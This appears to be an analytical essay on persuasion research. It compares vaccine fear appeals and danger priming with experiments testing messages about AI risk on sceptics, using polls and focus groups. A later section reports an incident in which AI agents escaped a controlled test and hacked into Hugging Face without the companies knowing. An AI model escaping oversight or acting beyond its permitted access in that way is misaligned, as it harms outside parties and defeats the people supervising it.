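One group received a three-part message about disease: a mother's account of her child's measles, photographs of children with measles, mumps and rubella, and three short warnings about the importance of vaccination. Another group read a correction of the myth that vaccines cause autism, and the third read an unrelated text. The table compares the change in attitude after the disease message with the change after the unrelated text.

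| Attitude on the first day | People compared | Effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 214 | +0.41 |
| Least favourable third | 67 | +0.79 |
| Middle third | 79 | +0.62 |
| Most favourable third | 68 | −0.44 (not significant) |

The disease message improved attitudes most among the people who liked vaccines least. Regression to the mean cannot explain this, because the study had a comparison group. The correction neither backfired nor measurably improved attitudes.

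The effects differed significantly between the three attitude groups, but this does not prove that sceptics are especially open to frightening stories. A ceiling effect probably contributed, because many people in the most favourable third already had the highest possible score. The effect in the middle third was also nearly as large as in the least favourable third. A simpler reading is that the message worked on people whose scores could still rise.

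The true effect is probably smaller than 0.79, because the least favourable third had only about 33 people per group and small studies tend to overestimate the effects they detect. But Horne and colleagues found effects above 0.5 in both the lower and middle thirds in an earlier pilot study, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

These "least favourable" participants were also not very hostile to vaccines. On a scale with a midpoint of 3.5, the whole sample averaged about 4.8 with a standard deviation of about 1.05, so the lowest third cannot have averaged below about 3.3. They were mostly lukewarm, like the least favourable parents in the 2014 trial. In *Don't try to convert the antivaccinators, instead target the fence-sitters*, Betsch, Korn and Holtmann (2015) disputed that such a message would work on real opponents and advised campaigners to concentrate on undecided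 people.

### Why the two trials may disagree

In the 2014 study, the mother's story and the pictures did not measurably raise anyone's intention to vaccinate, and each strengthened one false or exaggerated belief about vaccines. But when Horne and colleagues used a similar story and pictures, attitudes toward vaccines improved.

Both results could be right, because the researchers asked different questions. The 2014 team asked how likely side effects were. Horne's team asked, among other things, whether the risk of side effects outweighed the benefits of vaccines. Someone can come to think that side effects are more likely and still think better of the vaccine, as Horne and colleagues' own account of the decision implies. In simplified form, it is

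value of vaccinating = (chance that the vaccine works × chance of illness × value of staying healthy) − (chance of a side effect × harm from it)

Suppose a mother thinks the vaccine works 90% of the time, her son has a 10% chance of catching measles, and staying healthy is worth 100 points. The benefit is 0.9 × 0.1 × 100 = 9. She also sees a 2% chance of a side effect as bad as losing 200 points, so the harm is 4 and vaccinating is worth 5. A story then makes every danger seem twice as likely. The benefit rises to 18 and the harm to 8, so vaccinating is now worth 10. Danger priming has improved her opinion of the vaccine.

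The messages also differed. Horne's participants got all three parts, while each group of parents in 2014 got only one. Peters (2015), in *Countering antivaccination attitudes: don't twiddle the dials before examining the engine*, pointed out that Horne's warnings also stated that the vaccine prevents the diseases and that most vaccinated children will not get them. Perhaps those sentences improved attitudes, and the story and pictures contributed little. One statement on the attitude scale was that vaccination helps to stop the spread of disease, which is close to what people had just read in the warnings.

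Peters, a long-standing critic of fear appeals, also objected, less convincingly, that the longer texts had larger effects. The disease message was the longest and produced the largest change, followed by the correction and then the unrelated text. But three texts are too few to establish a pattern, and the correction was 58 words longer than the unrelated text with almost no extra effect. He was right that only the disease message had pictures, and that a small change in attitude immediately after reading may never affect what anyone does.

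The difference in participants probably matters less. Most of Horne's were not parents, but parents and non-parents reacted much alike. The studies also measured different outcomes, but this does not fully explain the conflict. Horne's effect on attitudes, 0.79 standard deviations, converts to an odds ratio of about 4.2. The 2014 data on intention to vaccinate among the parents least favourable to vaccines ruled out odds ratios above about 1.7 for the story and 2.3 for the pictures. Attitudes usually change more than intentions, so some gap is expected, but Horne's small groups may also have made the benefit look larger than it was.

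### Later tests of danger priming

Kuru and colleagues ran a much larger experiment during the 2019 measles outbreak in the United States. They showed each of 2,345 adults from a nationally representative panel one of six videos, which used real television news with the channels' logos removed.

In one video, a mother regretted vaccinating her first child, who she said had suffered severe side effects, and refused to vaccinate her second. In another, Anthony Fauci, then a senior government scientist, explained how contagious measles is and gave figures on the vaccine's safety and effectiveness. In a third, parents whose children had caught measles or could not safely get the vaccine blamed people who refused it. Two more videos showed the mother's story first, followed by either Fauci or the parents. The control group watched a video about aspirin. The table shows the effects of the first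 three videos compared with the aspirin video.

| Video | Perceived risk of the vaccine (1 to 4.25) | Support for pro-vaccine policies (1 to 5) | Odds of being likely to encourage other parents to vaccinate | Odds of agreeing to send a pro-vaccine letter to a politician |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side-effect story | +0.02 | −0.11 | 1.0 (0.7–1.5) | 0.9 (0.6–1.2) |
| Expert | −0.17 | +0.18 | 1.7 (1.2–2.5) | 1.5 (1.1–2.0) |
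| Parents' stories about measles | −0.02 | −0.10 | 1.1 (0.8–1.7) | 0.9 (0.6–1.2) |

The expert slightly improved all four outcomes. The parents' stories had no measurable effect on any of them. The side-effect story slightly reduced support for pro-vaccine policies, but the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the number of comparisons.

This is good evidence against danger priming of any meaningful size. If hearing about children with measles makes a vaccine seem more dangerous, the parents' stories should have raised its perceived risk. The estimated change was slightly below zero, and the data are hard to reconcile with a rise of more than about 0.05 points on a scale more than three points long. However, the 2014 researchers asked a narrower question about serious side effects, and their story followed one mother through a frightening illness, while the parents' stories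 covered several families.

The experiment does not settle whether experts persuade better than parents. Fauci talked about the vaccine's safety, while the parents mostly talked about the disease and other people's bad decisions, which may have irritated some viewers. Viewers also saw Fauci in early 2019, before the COVID-19 pandemic made him a divisive figure.

The side-effect story may have made the expert less persuasive. When the story came first, neither Fauci nor the parents measurably reduced the perceived risk of the vaccine. The pattern was weak and inconsistent across outcomes, and the researchers asked for a replication. If the effect is real, a story that has no effect by itself can still weaken the messages that follow it.

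The most alarming result about frightening pictures comes from the small experiment on students in Edinburgh and Naples. Pluviano and colleagues showed about 30 of them pictures of children with measles, mumps or rubella, with descriptions of the symptoms and a warning, addressed to "you", about what may happen if you do not vaccinate your child. These students then rated serious side effects from vaccines as more likely than the control group did. The gap was 0.67 points on a six-point scale immediately afterwards and 2.17 points a week later.

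That is about 1.7 times the standard deviation of everyone's answers that week, an unusually large effect for three pictures. The timing is also odd. If the students had mistaken their unease about the pictures for unease about vaccines, the effect should have faded as they calmed down, but it more than tripled. Their reluctance to vaccinate also grew by 0.6 points during the week, though it did not end up measurably higher than the control group's.

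Ecker and colleagues used the same pictures on British adults and found no backfire on any measure, either immediately or after a week. With about 76 people per group, they had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.45 standard deviations, so they would almost certainly have detected one near 1.7. The small group with the strongest doubts about vaccines showed no backfire either.

Danger priming may still happen with certain stories or questions, since the story in the 2014 experiment had a fairly clear effect on belief in side effects. But nobody has shown that it occurs reliably, and the larger later experiments did not find it. Campaigners have more reason to worry that a vivid story will have no effect than that it will cause danger priming.

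### Stories compared with statistics

*Tailoring interventions to suit self-reported format preference does not decrease vaccine hesitancy* reports that earlier research has had mixed results and suggests that anecdotes have a small or very small advantage over numbers, though many communicators assume that stories persuade better. The researchers also tested messages about the flu vaccine and asked people how these had affected their intention to get vaccinated.

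| Reported effect | Statistics | Anecdote | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increased intention | 20.7% | 10.5% | 1.0% |
| No effect | 71.1% | 77.6% | 93.2% |
| Decreased intention | 8.3% | 11.8% | 5.8% |

More people said the statistics raised their intention than said an anecdote did. Among those who read an anecdote, about as many reported a decrease as an increase. But such self-reports are unreliable, and almost 6% of the control group reported a decrease without reading either message. The figures are consistent with most people reacting little to either kind of message, and they don't support the idea that stories are clearly better.

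*Nudging toward vaccination* (Reñosa, Landicho and colleagues, 2021) is a systematic review of 48 studies on small changes to how people decide whether to get vaccinated, including the use of dramatic stories and graphic images. The most promising evidence was for offering incentives, making information more noticeable, and using messengers whom people trust.

Talking to someone who has had a disease may do more than reading a short story on a screen. For *Combating Vaccine Hesitancy with Vaccine-Preventable Disease Familiarization*, American researchers randomly assigned some college students to interview people who had experienced a vaccine-preventable disease. The interviews improved the attitudes of vaccine-hesitant students. Hesitant students also became more favourable to vaccines in a course that discussed the diseases at length, but not in one that dealt mostly with vaccine safety.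 The interview result is stronger evidence than the course results, because students in different courses can differ in other ways. The benefit of the interviews may not come from vividness alone, since students could also ask questions of someone who wasn't running a campaign.

### Why fear needs a remedy

A *fear appeal* is a message meant to persuade people by describing a threat to them. The most influential theory of when fear appeals work is the *extended parallel process model*, which the communication researcher Kim Witte developed in the 1990s. According to Witte, people who receive a frightening message make two judgements.

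People who see a frightening health message first judge the threat: how bad it would be and how likely it is to happen to them. If it seems trivial or remote, they lose interest. If it seems serious, they feel afraid and go on to judge *efficacy*, which means whether a protective action works and whether they can take it. Both parts matter. A smoker may agree that quitting would protect his lungs but be sure that he could never do it. Another may think he could quit easily but that, after thirty years of smoking, it would no longer help.

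If people believe they can protect themselves effectively, they try to control the danger, for example by getting vaccinated. If they don't, they try to control their fear instead. They may avoid the subject, get angry at whoever raised it, or tell themselves that scientists exaggerate. The same frightening picture can therefore lead one person to act and another to deny the problem, and making it more frightening could increase denial in someone who sees no way out.

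*The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* cites the psychologists Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore, who argued that fear alone does not predict what someone will do. A frightened person might sell shares, check the weather forecast or run, so a campaigner who frightens people also needs to tell them what to do.

A parent who fears a vaccine does not see it as a safe remedy, so a campaigner who warns her about the disease is asking her to accept one danger to escape another. The theory would predict more denial from her than from a parent who trusts the vaccine but has been slow to book an appointment. Vaccination otherwise looks like a good subject for a fear appeal, because one or two injections protect a child for years, and Pluviano and colleagues note that fear appeals seem to work better for one-time actions than for repeated ones.

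Smokers illustrate the other part of efficacy, because they can doubt their ability to quit even if they do not fear quitting. Pluviano and colleagues describe a study by Guillaumier and colleagues in which highly emotional smoking warnings with vivid pictures did not motivate smokers to quit. This fits the theory, though nicotine addiction would also make quitting difficult for smokers who did not deny the danger.

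### What researchers dispute about fear appeals

Public-health bodies disagree about whether to frighten people. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* reports that the CDC favours fear appeals, while the Drug Free Action Alliance, an American prevention group, considers them ineffective.

The main evidence for fear appeals is a 2015 meta-analysis by Tannenbaum and colleagues. They found that fear appeals generally improve attitudes, intentions and behaviour, especially under certain conditions, such as when the message also tells people how to protect themselves. They found no conditions in which fear appeals backfire.

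Kok, Peters and colleagues (2018), in *Ignoring theory and misinterpreting evidence*, reviewed the research on fear appeals and concluded that it does not support positive effects. They accept that frightened people may change their behaviour when efficacy is high, but they think this happens only in specific and rare circumstances. According to *What constitutes evidence that fear appeals have positive effects on health behaviour?*, a commentary on their paper, their argument rests partly on the claim that smokers have little confidence in their ability to quit.

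Much of the dispute is about which experiments count as evidence. Suppose a health department puts up posters with a picture of a diseased lung and the number of a helpline, and more smokers quit than in a town without posters. The picture may have persuaded them, or the helpline may explain the whole difference. To separate the two effects, researchers need four groups, who see the picture, the number, both or neither, and they need to check who quits in each group.

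In *Threatening communication*, Peters, Ruiter and Kok re-examined the research and accepted only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured behaviour. Six studies qualified, and in these a stronger threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high. That supports Witte's theory, but six studies are weak evidence for a rule about every health campaign.

White and Albarracín (2018), in *Investigating Belief Falsehood*, replied that fear appeals do change behaviour in laboratory experiments. This answers the claim that there is no evidence of this effect, but a similar message might not change a habit outside the laboratory, where people can look away and have months to forget it.

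Research on fear appeals in vaccine messages also rarely measures behavior. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a systematic review of 54 articles, found that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions, and made people more likely to look for information and recommend vaccination to others. Only one of the studies measured whether people got vaccinated. Sato and Takasaki compared flipcharts about tetanus with and without a fear appeal and found no difference in vaccination.

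Evidence on how to describe a choice also supports fear appeals less than the 2014 team had hoped when they drew on prospect theory. *How can we better frame COVID-19 public health messages?* cites a meta-analysis of 93 studies with 21,656 participants, in which messages about the benefits of preventing disease persuaded people slightly more than messages about what people lose by failing to prevent it. Messages about losses do not always frighten people, so this is only indirect evidence about fear appeals.

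Both sides could agree that a frightening message should come with a remedy people believe in and can use. Their disagreement matters more when there is no such remedy. Kok's side would expect people to become defensive, while Tannenbaum's results suggest that the message might be less effective but would be unlikely to make matters worse.

### When people underrate a danger

Many vaccine-hesitant parents fear the vaccine itself, which makes them different from AI-risk sceptics. Homeowners who ignore the risk of storms are a closer parallel. They may think a destructive storm is unlikely, or that it will happen to someone else, but few of them fear protective measures such as stronger roof tiles.

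Bartsch and colleagues tested testimonials on German homeowners, many of whom are poorly prepared for extreme weather. They used a government website with videos about storms and hail. Some homeowners saw the original videos, in which people described what the weather had done to their homes, while others saw the same videos with these testimonials cut out. Everyone could then browse the website's information about the risks.

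The testimonials made viewers feel more empathy. Viewers who felt more empathy also thought more about the issue and saw more risk to themselves and others. They were more inclined to protect their homes and share the website with other homeowners.

The researchers randomly assigned the testimonials, but not how much empathy people felt. A woman who already worried about hail might be more likely both to sympathise with a man whose windows it smashed and to protect her own house. The link between empathy and intention therefore does not prove that the testimonials made people more willing to act. The researchers also measured only intentions, not whether anyone called a roofer. Still, the results fit the account of how stories should work, and they come from people who had ignored a danger but had not rejected the remedy.

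The parallel with AI fails on efficacy. A worried homeowner can protect her own house whatever her neighbours do, but someone who becomes convinced that AI threatens human survival cannot protect his family on his own. He can vote, donate or write to a politician, and may doubt that any of this will help. Witte's theory predicts that he will be tempted to play down the danger, especially if a campaigner frightens him and suggests nothing he can do. The health experiments do not test how strong that temptation is when the remedy depends on governments and companies.

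COVID-19 is a somewhat closer comparison, because governments asked people to accept restrictions for everyone's protection as well as their own. *Accepting Restrictions and Compliance With Recommended Preventive Behaviors for COVID-19* cites a study in which people with a more fearful temperament were more willing to accept restrictions meant to slow the spread of the virus. This doesn't show that frightening messages would have the same effect. Fearful people may have accepted the rules for reasons that would not apply to someone who thought the virus was harmless, even after seeing a frightening advertisement.

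## Vivid stories of harm from AI

A parent who reads a mother's story about measles weighs two dangers, the disease and the vaccine. Vaccine campaigners want the parent to fear only the disease, so the story hurts their campaign if it also raises fear of the vaccine. A story about harm from AI is meant to make people fear AI itself, so it helps the campaign if a report about a chatbot that harmed a teenager makes a reader uneasy about AI in general.

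A vivid story of harm from AI won't always increase support for strict AI rules, because people can also see dangers in the rules. Suppose a voter gives the rules 4 points for the accidents they would prevent and takes away 6 for the risk that China pulls ahead. He is against them by 2 points. If a story makes every danger seem twice as large, he gives the rules 8 points and takes away 12, so he is now against them by 4. The same story would make a voter who saw no danger in the rules like them more.

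A story about AI can also fail because people don't believe it, especially if it sounds like a film, or because they distrust whoever tells it. Others may believe the story but decide that they can do nothing, as Witte's theory of fear appeals predicts when people see no remedy. Ron Theusch, the truck driver who brought up *Terminator*, told the pollsters, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it", according to the Los Angeles Times.

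A story may also make readers fear only the kind of harm it describes. A father who reads about the teenager may take away his son's chatbot without considering whether AI threatens human survival.

### Experiments with stories, headlines and articles

Researchers have tested at least four kinds of frightening messages about AI on the public. None of the researchers reported separate effects for people who doubted the danger beforehand, and only two of the four experiments had a comparison group that got neither a frightening nor a reassuring message.

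| Message | People | Compared with people who got no such message |
|---|---|---|
| Stories about one victim, or statistics about many | 1,794 | No |
| Headlines about extinction | 10,800 | Yes |
| A news article about AI's risks | 3,165 | Yes |
| Published articles about catastrophe | 97 | No |

*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes the first experiment, which Tabi Ward led for her honours thesis. Her team wrote short stories about dangers such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and chemical weapons. Each story had two versions, one about a single victim and one that gave statistics on the scale of the problem. Participants from the United States, Britain and Australia rated their concern about AI before and after reading one story.

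Concern rose after people read the stories, and it rose more when the story was about one victim. The difference was statistically significant but only 0.06 points, which is tiny on any common rating scale. This fits the slight average effect Lee and Feeley found for identified victims in general.

The researchers think vividness explains the gap. Readers rated the one-victim stories as more vivid, and little of the gap remained once the researchers controlled for those ratings. But the link may run the other way, as with empathy in the study of German homeowners. Readers may have rated a story as vivid because they were already alarmed.

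The most compelling story was about one victim of a nerve agent that AI had designed. It was also the only one about an imaginary future event, while the others came from news reports. Perhaps people don't need a real event to be moved, or perhaps a nerve agent is more frightening than a biased camera.

Everyone in this experiment read a story, so it can't show how much of the rise in concern the stories caused. Some people may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find and answered accordingly. But Ward's team measured concern beforehand, so someone could use their data to check whether a story about a single victim raises doubters' concern more than statistics do.

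Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the common complaint that extinction warnings draw attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. They ran three experiments in 2024, mostly with Americans. Some participants saw five headlines with short lead texts about AI as a catastrophic risk. Others saw headlines about present harms or about benefits, and a control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ only in content.

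The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, on a scale from 1 to 5. People in the third experiment also answered on a scale from 1 to 10, and those ratings rose by 0.31 points. Relative to the length of each scale, this rise was about half as large as the one on the 1 to 5 scale, and it was not statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of tests.

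"Capability" is also a vague measure. The researchers asked how likely AI was to cause a problem or be capable of causing it. Someone can think AI is capable of wiping out humanity without expecting that to happen or worrying about it.

The headlines did not reliably make present harms seem smaller. The table shows how they changed people's ratings of those harms, compared with seeing no headlines.

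| Rating of present harms | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| How likely they are (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| How much impact they would have (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

After the adjustment, only the rise of 0.18 was statistically significant. The drop of 0.42 was just short of significance and did not appear again in the larger third experiment.

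These averages could hide a backfire among sceptics. Hoes and Gilardi balanced their samples by ideology and published their data, so other researchers could at least compare conservatives with liberals.

A longer text had larger effects in an experiment published in Science Communication in 2025. American researchers surveyed a sample that matched the national population on age, education and other traits. Everyone read a one-sentence definition of AI, and the control group read nothing more. Other participants also read a mock news article of about 400 words on either AI's benefits or its risks, such as serious errors, surveillance and pupils who never learn to write.

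On seven-point scales, the article about risks worsened people's expectations of AI's effects on jobs, health care and other parts of life by 0.80 points. It lowered support for further development by 0.67 points but raised support for federal regulation by only 0.21. People's beliefs about AI therefore changed much more than their views on regulation, as we would expect from the research on vaccine corrections. Many people may also have supported regulation already, which would have left little room for their support to rise.

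People who read about AI's risks in this experiment also became less inclined to think that science solves problems and more inclined to think that it creates new ones. The shift was small, at 0.22 points, but it could matter to campaigners who plan to quote scientists in their next message.

The article's true effects may be smaller than these figures. The researchers removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but they couldn't apply this check to the control group, which had no article to read. The remaining readers may therefore have been more attentive than the control group.

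In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 97 Americans excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks and other severe harms from AI. Afterwards, the readers viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less confidence that testing can make AI safe. The evidence was inconclusive on whether they became more worried about humans losing control of AI, the belief closest to existential risk. The researchers also asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, which may explain part of the drop in confidence. The researchers could have checked this against the other 718 participants, who read neutral articles, but they compared the 97 only with their own earlier answers.

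The experiment mainly tested whether describing AI as though it were a person affects how much a text changes readers' views. Of the 718 people, those whose articles mentioned how AI systems "think" and "make decisions" changed their views about as much as those whose articles avoided such words. A campaigner who suspects that sceptics will scoff at talk of what an AI "wants" can probably leave it out without making the text much less persuasive.

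Nobody has experienced human extinction, so nobody can give a testimonial about it. One way around this is to have people write a story about their own life as if a distant risk had come true. *The As-If Machine* (2026) describes an AI system that helps them do this, and reports two randomised experiments, one on science funding (1,007 people) and one on protecting satellites from hackers (894 people). In both, people who wrote such a story felt closer to the risk than people who read an expert's text about it, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations.

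The effects on policy views were less consistent. Compared with writing about an unrelated topic, the personal story shifted attitudes on satellites by 0.67 standard deviations, but the shift on science funding was 0.10 and not statistically significant. Neither story was about harm from AI. The method also made the risks feel closer to people with an unfavourable view of AI, who had reason to distrust the tool but did not necessarily doubt the danger in the story.

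### Which messages people prefer

Campaigners often ask the public which of several stories is best. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports one such ranking. Two of its four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to mobilise the public on AI's risks. The others work for the campaign agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations.

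In October 2025, 1,063 Americans each answered 15 questions. For each question, they read four short messages, selected at random from a set of 18, and chose the most and the least compelling. Each message therefore appeared about 3,500 times. The researchers wanted to know which messages would make people act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

The three messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children. Weapons of mass destruction ranked in the middle, inequality and mental health did poorly, and existential risk came last. Its best result was among people aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth of the six themes.

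One of the weakest messages was a one-sentence story: "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." But something that short is hardly a fair test of storytelling. Ward's participants read a longer account of a victim.

This was a forced choice, so messages about extinction could raise everyone's concern and still come last. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that a popular movement focused on catastrophic risks would be difficult to build and might be counterproductive. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death and have no experience of an AI takeover to relate the warnings to, but acknowledge that they have not tested these explanations for AI. The ranking can't show whether the messages reduced anyone's concern. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments could have detected a backfire on average, but they found instead that headlines about extinction made a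 catastrophe seem more plausible.

Although the message about jobs ranked first, it may not lead people to political action. In the foundation's focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and they often saw retraining as their own responsibility. A worker might find the message about jobs the most compelling and then enroll in a course rather than sign a petition.

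The researchers broke the ranking down by age, sex and vote, but not by doubt about AI's risks. Weapons ranked high mainly among Trump voters and the oldest participants. Ward's most compelling story was also about a weapon, so a story about terrorists with an AI-designed nerve agent may be worth testing on conservative doubters.

### Executives' warnings and the Hugging Face break-in

In the summer of 2026, the message-testing firm Engagious ran focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In these *dial tests*, participants turned a dial to show how they felt about what they were hearing. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the script began with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, moved on to future catastrophes, and ended with proposals for regulation.

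In July the script told participants to worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

Soon afterwards, more details emerged about a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. AI agents from OpenAI had escaped a controlled test and hacked into its systems. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that neither company knew about it at first. For the August groups, Engagious replaced the three executives with a simple account of the break-in. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the account had a sizeable persuasive effect and that talk of future dangers no longer seemed like fearmongering.

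This is the most encouraging evidence that a story can sway people who dismiss warnings, but it is weak. Engagious did not randomly assign participants to scripts, so the August participants may have been easier to persuade. The firm also changed other parts of the script. It dropped a claim that AI makes people dumber, which AI users didn't believe about themselves, and said instead that AI is dehumanising. It also began to admit that the danger sounds like science fiction.

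That admission may have made some doubters less defensive. The August participants brought up *Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Star Trek* but apparently didn't use them to dismiss the danger. To find out what made the difference, researchers could recruit conservatives, identify the doubters among them, and then randomly give some participants the executives' warnings, others an account of the break-in, and others neither.

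The participants did not need to fear a catastrophe to support safeguards. In July they backed all six proposals in the script whether or not they worried about future disasters:

- tests of AI systems by the Department of Energy
- compulsory reports of worrying incidents
- a "kill switch" for use in a crisis
- stronger export controls on AI chips
- state safety laws if Congress does nothing
- more say for citizens over data centres

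Conservatives accepted regulation grudgingly and preferred specific rules to the idea of "more regulation". Some conservative men feared that China would ignore any limits the United States set for itself. This is the second danger that could make people respond to a frightening story by opposing regulation, but most of these men wanted a binding international agreement rather than no rules. Some liberals doubted that the rules would work, including one woman who asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?"

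Fear probably still affects how much people want safety when they have to give something up for it. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people to choose between regulatory options, some that prioritized safety and others that prioritized innovation. People who saw AI as more of a risk than an opportunity preferred safety much more strongly. This is only a correlation, but it is a reason to be cautious about the focus groups, where participants could approve of six safeguards without giving anything up.

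### Whether real events moved doubters

In the Seismic Foundation's focus groups, people repeatedly mentioned two teenagers who had used AI chatbots and died by suicide: Sewell Setzer III, 14, from Florida, and Adam Raine, 16, from California. Setzer's mother brought a wrongful-death suit against the chatbot company Character.AI, and Raine's death also led to a lawsuit. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) lists Setzer's case among other cases of alleged harm.

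The two deaths drew far more public interest than warnings about extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues show that Google searches for "AI suicide" jumped in October 2024, when the press covered Setzer's death, and again in August 2025 with the news about Raine. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero for years, even after the 2023 extinction statement and an international summit on AI safety, and rose only in August 2025.

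People may search for a story without changing their minds, and nobody knows how many of those who searched had doubted the risks of AI. Many parents were also worried before they could have heard of Raine. In the foundation's June 2025 survey of five countries, 69% of parents worried that their child might form a romantic relationship with an AI.

These stories also would not necessarily persuade anyone that AI threatens human survival. Someone can be appalled by a boy's death, want strict rules for chatbots and still think extinction is a fantasy. Trippenbach and colleagues hope the rules would help anyway, since safety tests, independent audits and legal liability could also reduce larger dangers. They acknowledge that politicians might only set age limits for chatbots.

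Polls from after the summer of 2026 might show whether real events persuade doubters about larger dangers. The Reuters/Ipsos poll in The Straits Times found in September that 39% of Americans thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August. But with 1,277 people in the September sample and perhaps as many in August, chance alone could produce a difference of almost 4 points. The August poll is also a poor baseline because it probably came after the first news of the break-in.

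YouGov's figures on extinction cover a longer period and separate liberals from conservatives. Between 2023 and 2026, concern rose by 19 points among liberals and fell by one point among conservatives. If the Hugging Face break-in had persuaded many conservatives, their figure should have been higher by September. The incidents may not explain the rise among liberals either, since an earlier YouGov report had already found more Americans worried about extinction than in March 2025.

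Other polls also found a party gap after the incidents. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. In the polling reported by the Los Angeles Times, about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans said AI was developing too fast. But the gap depends on the question, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that views of AI did not closely follow party.

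Gallup (2026) found that the share of Republicans who trusted businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 41% in 2025 to 35%, the largest drop of any political group, though Republicans were still the most trusting. The survey question covers every kind of business and every use of AI, so the drop may have nothing to do with rogue agents.

The flat figure for conservatives is consistent with the focus groups. Most of the August participants had never heard of the break-in, whereas 69% of Americans in the Reuters/Ipsos poll said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. Many conservatives may therefore have heard the executives' warnings, which failed in July, but missed the break-in story that seemed to work in August.

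Polls like these also don't show how individual doubters' views change. Concern among conservatives could stay at 44% if the break-in alarmed some of them while others relaxed because President Trump rejected a slowdown. A pollster would have to question the same people before and after an incident, which is hard because incidents are rarely predictable. The voter poll that Jain described included a question about extinction shortly before the break-in, so a pollster could now put the same question to the same voters.

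### What one story can prove

A story can make people more concerned about a harm without showing them how common it is. Suppose 500 million people use chatbots. If chatbots contribute to the death of one user in 10 million, there will be 50 such deaths, and at one in 100,000 there will be 5,000. A campaigner needs only one death to tell a moving story and will find one in either case, so readers learn almost nothing from the story about which rate is right.

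Trippenbach and colleagues accept that the news about Raine may lead people to overestimate how often such deaths happen. They still think stories of present harm can help put AI on the political agenda, "regardless of how common they may be". This should trouble anyone who objects when a mother's story about vaccine side effects frightens other parents, because both kinds of story work in the same way. The imaginary nerve-agent story is also a warning, because it moved people even though the event had not happened. Even *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* cautions that vividness can go too far, as the television series *Chernobyl* may have done for nuclear power. A sceptic who does not let one sad case change his estimate may be reasoning well.

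Many doubts about AI are about whether something happens at all, not how often. Some respondents to Rethink Priorities' survey, for example, thought that AI does nothing without an instruction. One well-documented case is enough to refute a claim that something never happens, so the Hugging Face break-in is evidence against this kind of doubt. A dry report of the break-in would be equally good evidence, but fewer people would read it.

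Nobody can calculate the chance of extinction by counting past cases, so people have to judge the danger partly from smaller failures. But these support only limited conclusions. The break-in shows that agents can escape a test and attack an outside company. A sceptic can accept this and still expect people to catch such agents before they do irreparable harm.

Campaigners can meet much of the objection by saying how common the harm is, or that nobody knows. Ward's results suggest that this would reduce concern only slightly, because people who read statistics instead of a victim's story ended up only 0.06 points less concerned. However, she did not test a story and statistics together, and if the harm is very rare, the figure may well make people worry less, which would be justified.

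## Arguments and corrections given to people who doubt AI risk

A doctor who tells parents that vaccines do not cause autism is correcting a mistake, because researchers have followed hundreds of thousands of children and found no link. Nobody can check a forecast about AI in that way before the event. A campaigner who tells a sceptic that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 20% rather than 1% is replacing one forecast with another, and there are well-informed people who hold each.

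### What a correction can settle

*Why They Disagree*, a working paper about debates on the Lex Fridman podcast, divides the premises of arguments about AI risk into four kinds: definitional, factual, causal and moral. Two friends arguing about whether AI will destroy humanity may mean different things by "destroy" (definitional). They may also disagree about whether an AI agent has ever attacked a company outside its test (factual), whether more capable systems would seek power (causal), or how much a small chance of extinction should count against cheaper medicines (moral). Evidence can settle the factual dispute today, and agreeing on what "destroy" means might help with the definitional one, but the causal and moral disputes would remain.

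The results of expert surveys are facts, even though the forecasts they record are not. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer was 5%, but the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave much higher figures. A campaigner could accurately quote the mean to alarm people or the median to calm them.

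An honest correction can therefore lower someone's concern as well as raise it.

| What someone says | Can a correction settle it? | Likely effect on concern |
|---|---|---|
| "No serious researcher thinks AI could wipe us out" | Yes, with the 2023 survey | Raises it |
| "Most AI researchers expect AI to wipe us out" | Yes, with the same survey | Lowers it |
| "AI agents never attack anything outside their tests" | Yes, with the Hugging Face break-in | Raises it |
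| "We could always switch off a dangerous AI" | No, it depends on future systems | |
| "AI will probably wipe us out this century" | No, it is a forecast | |

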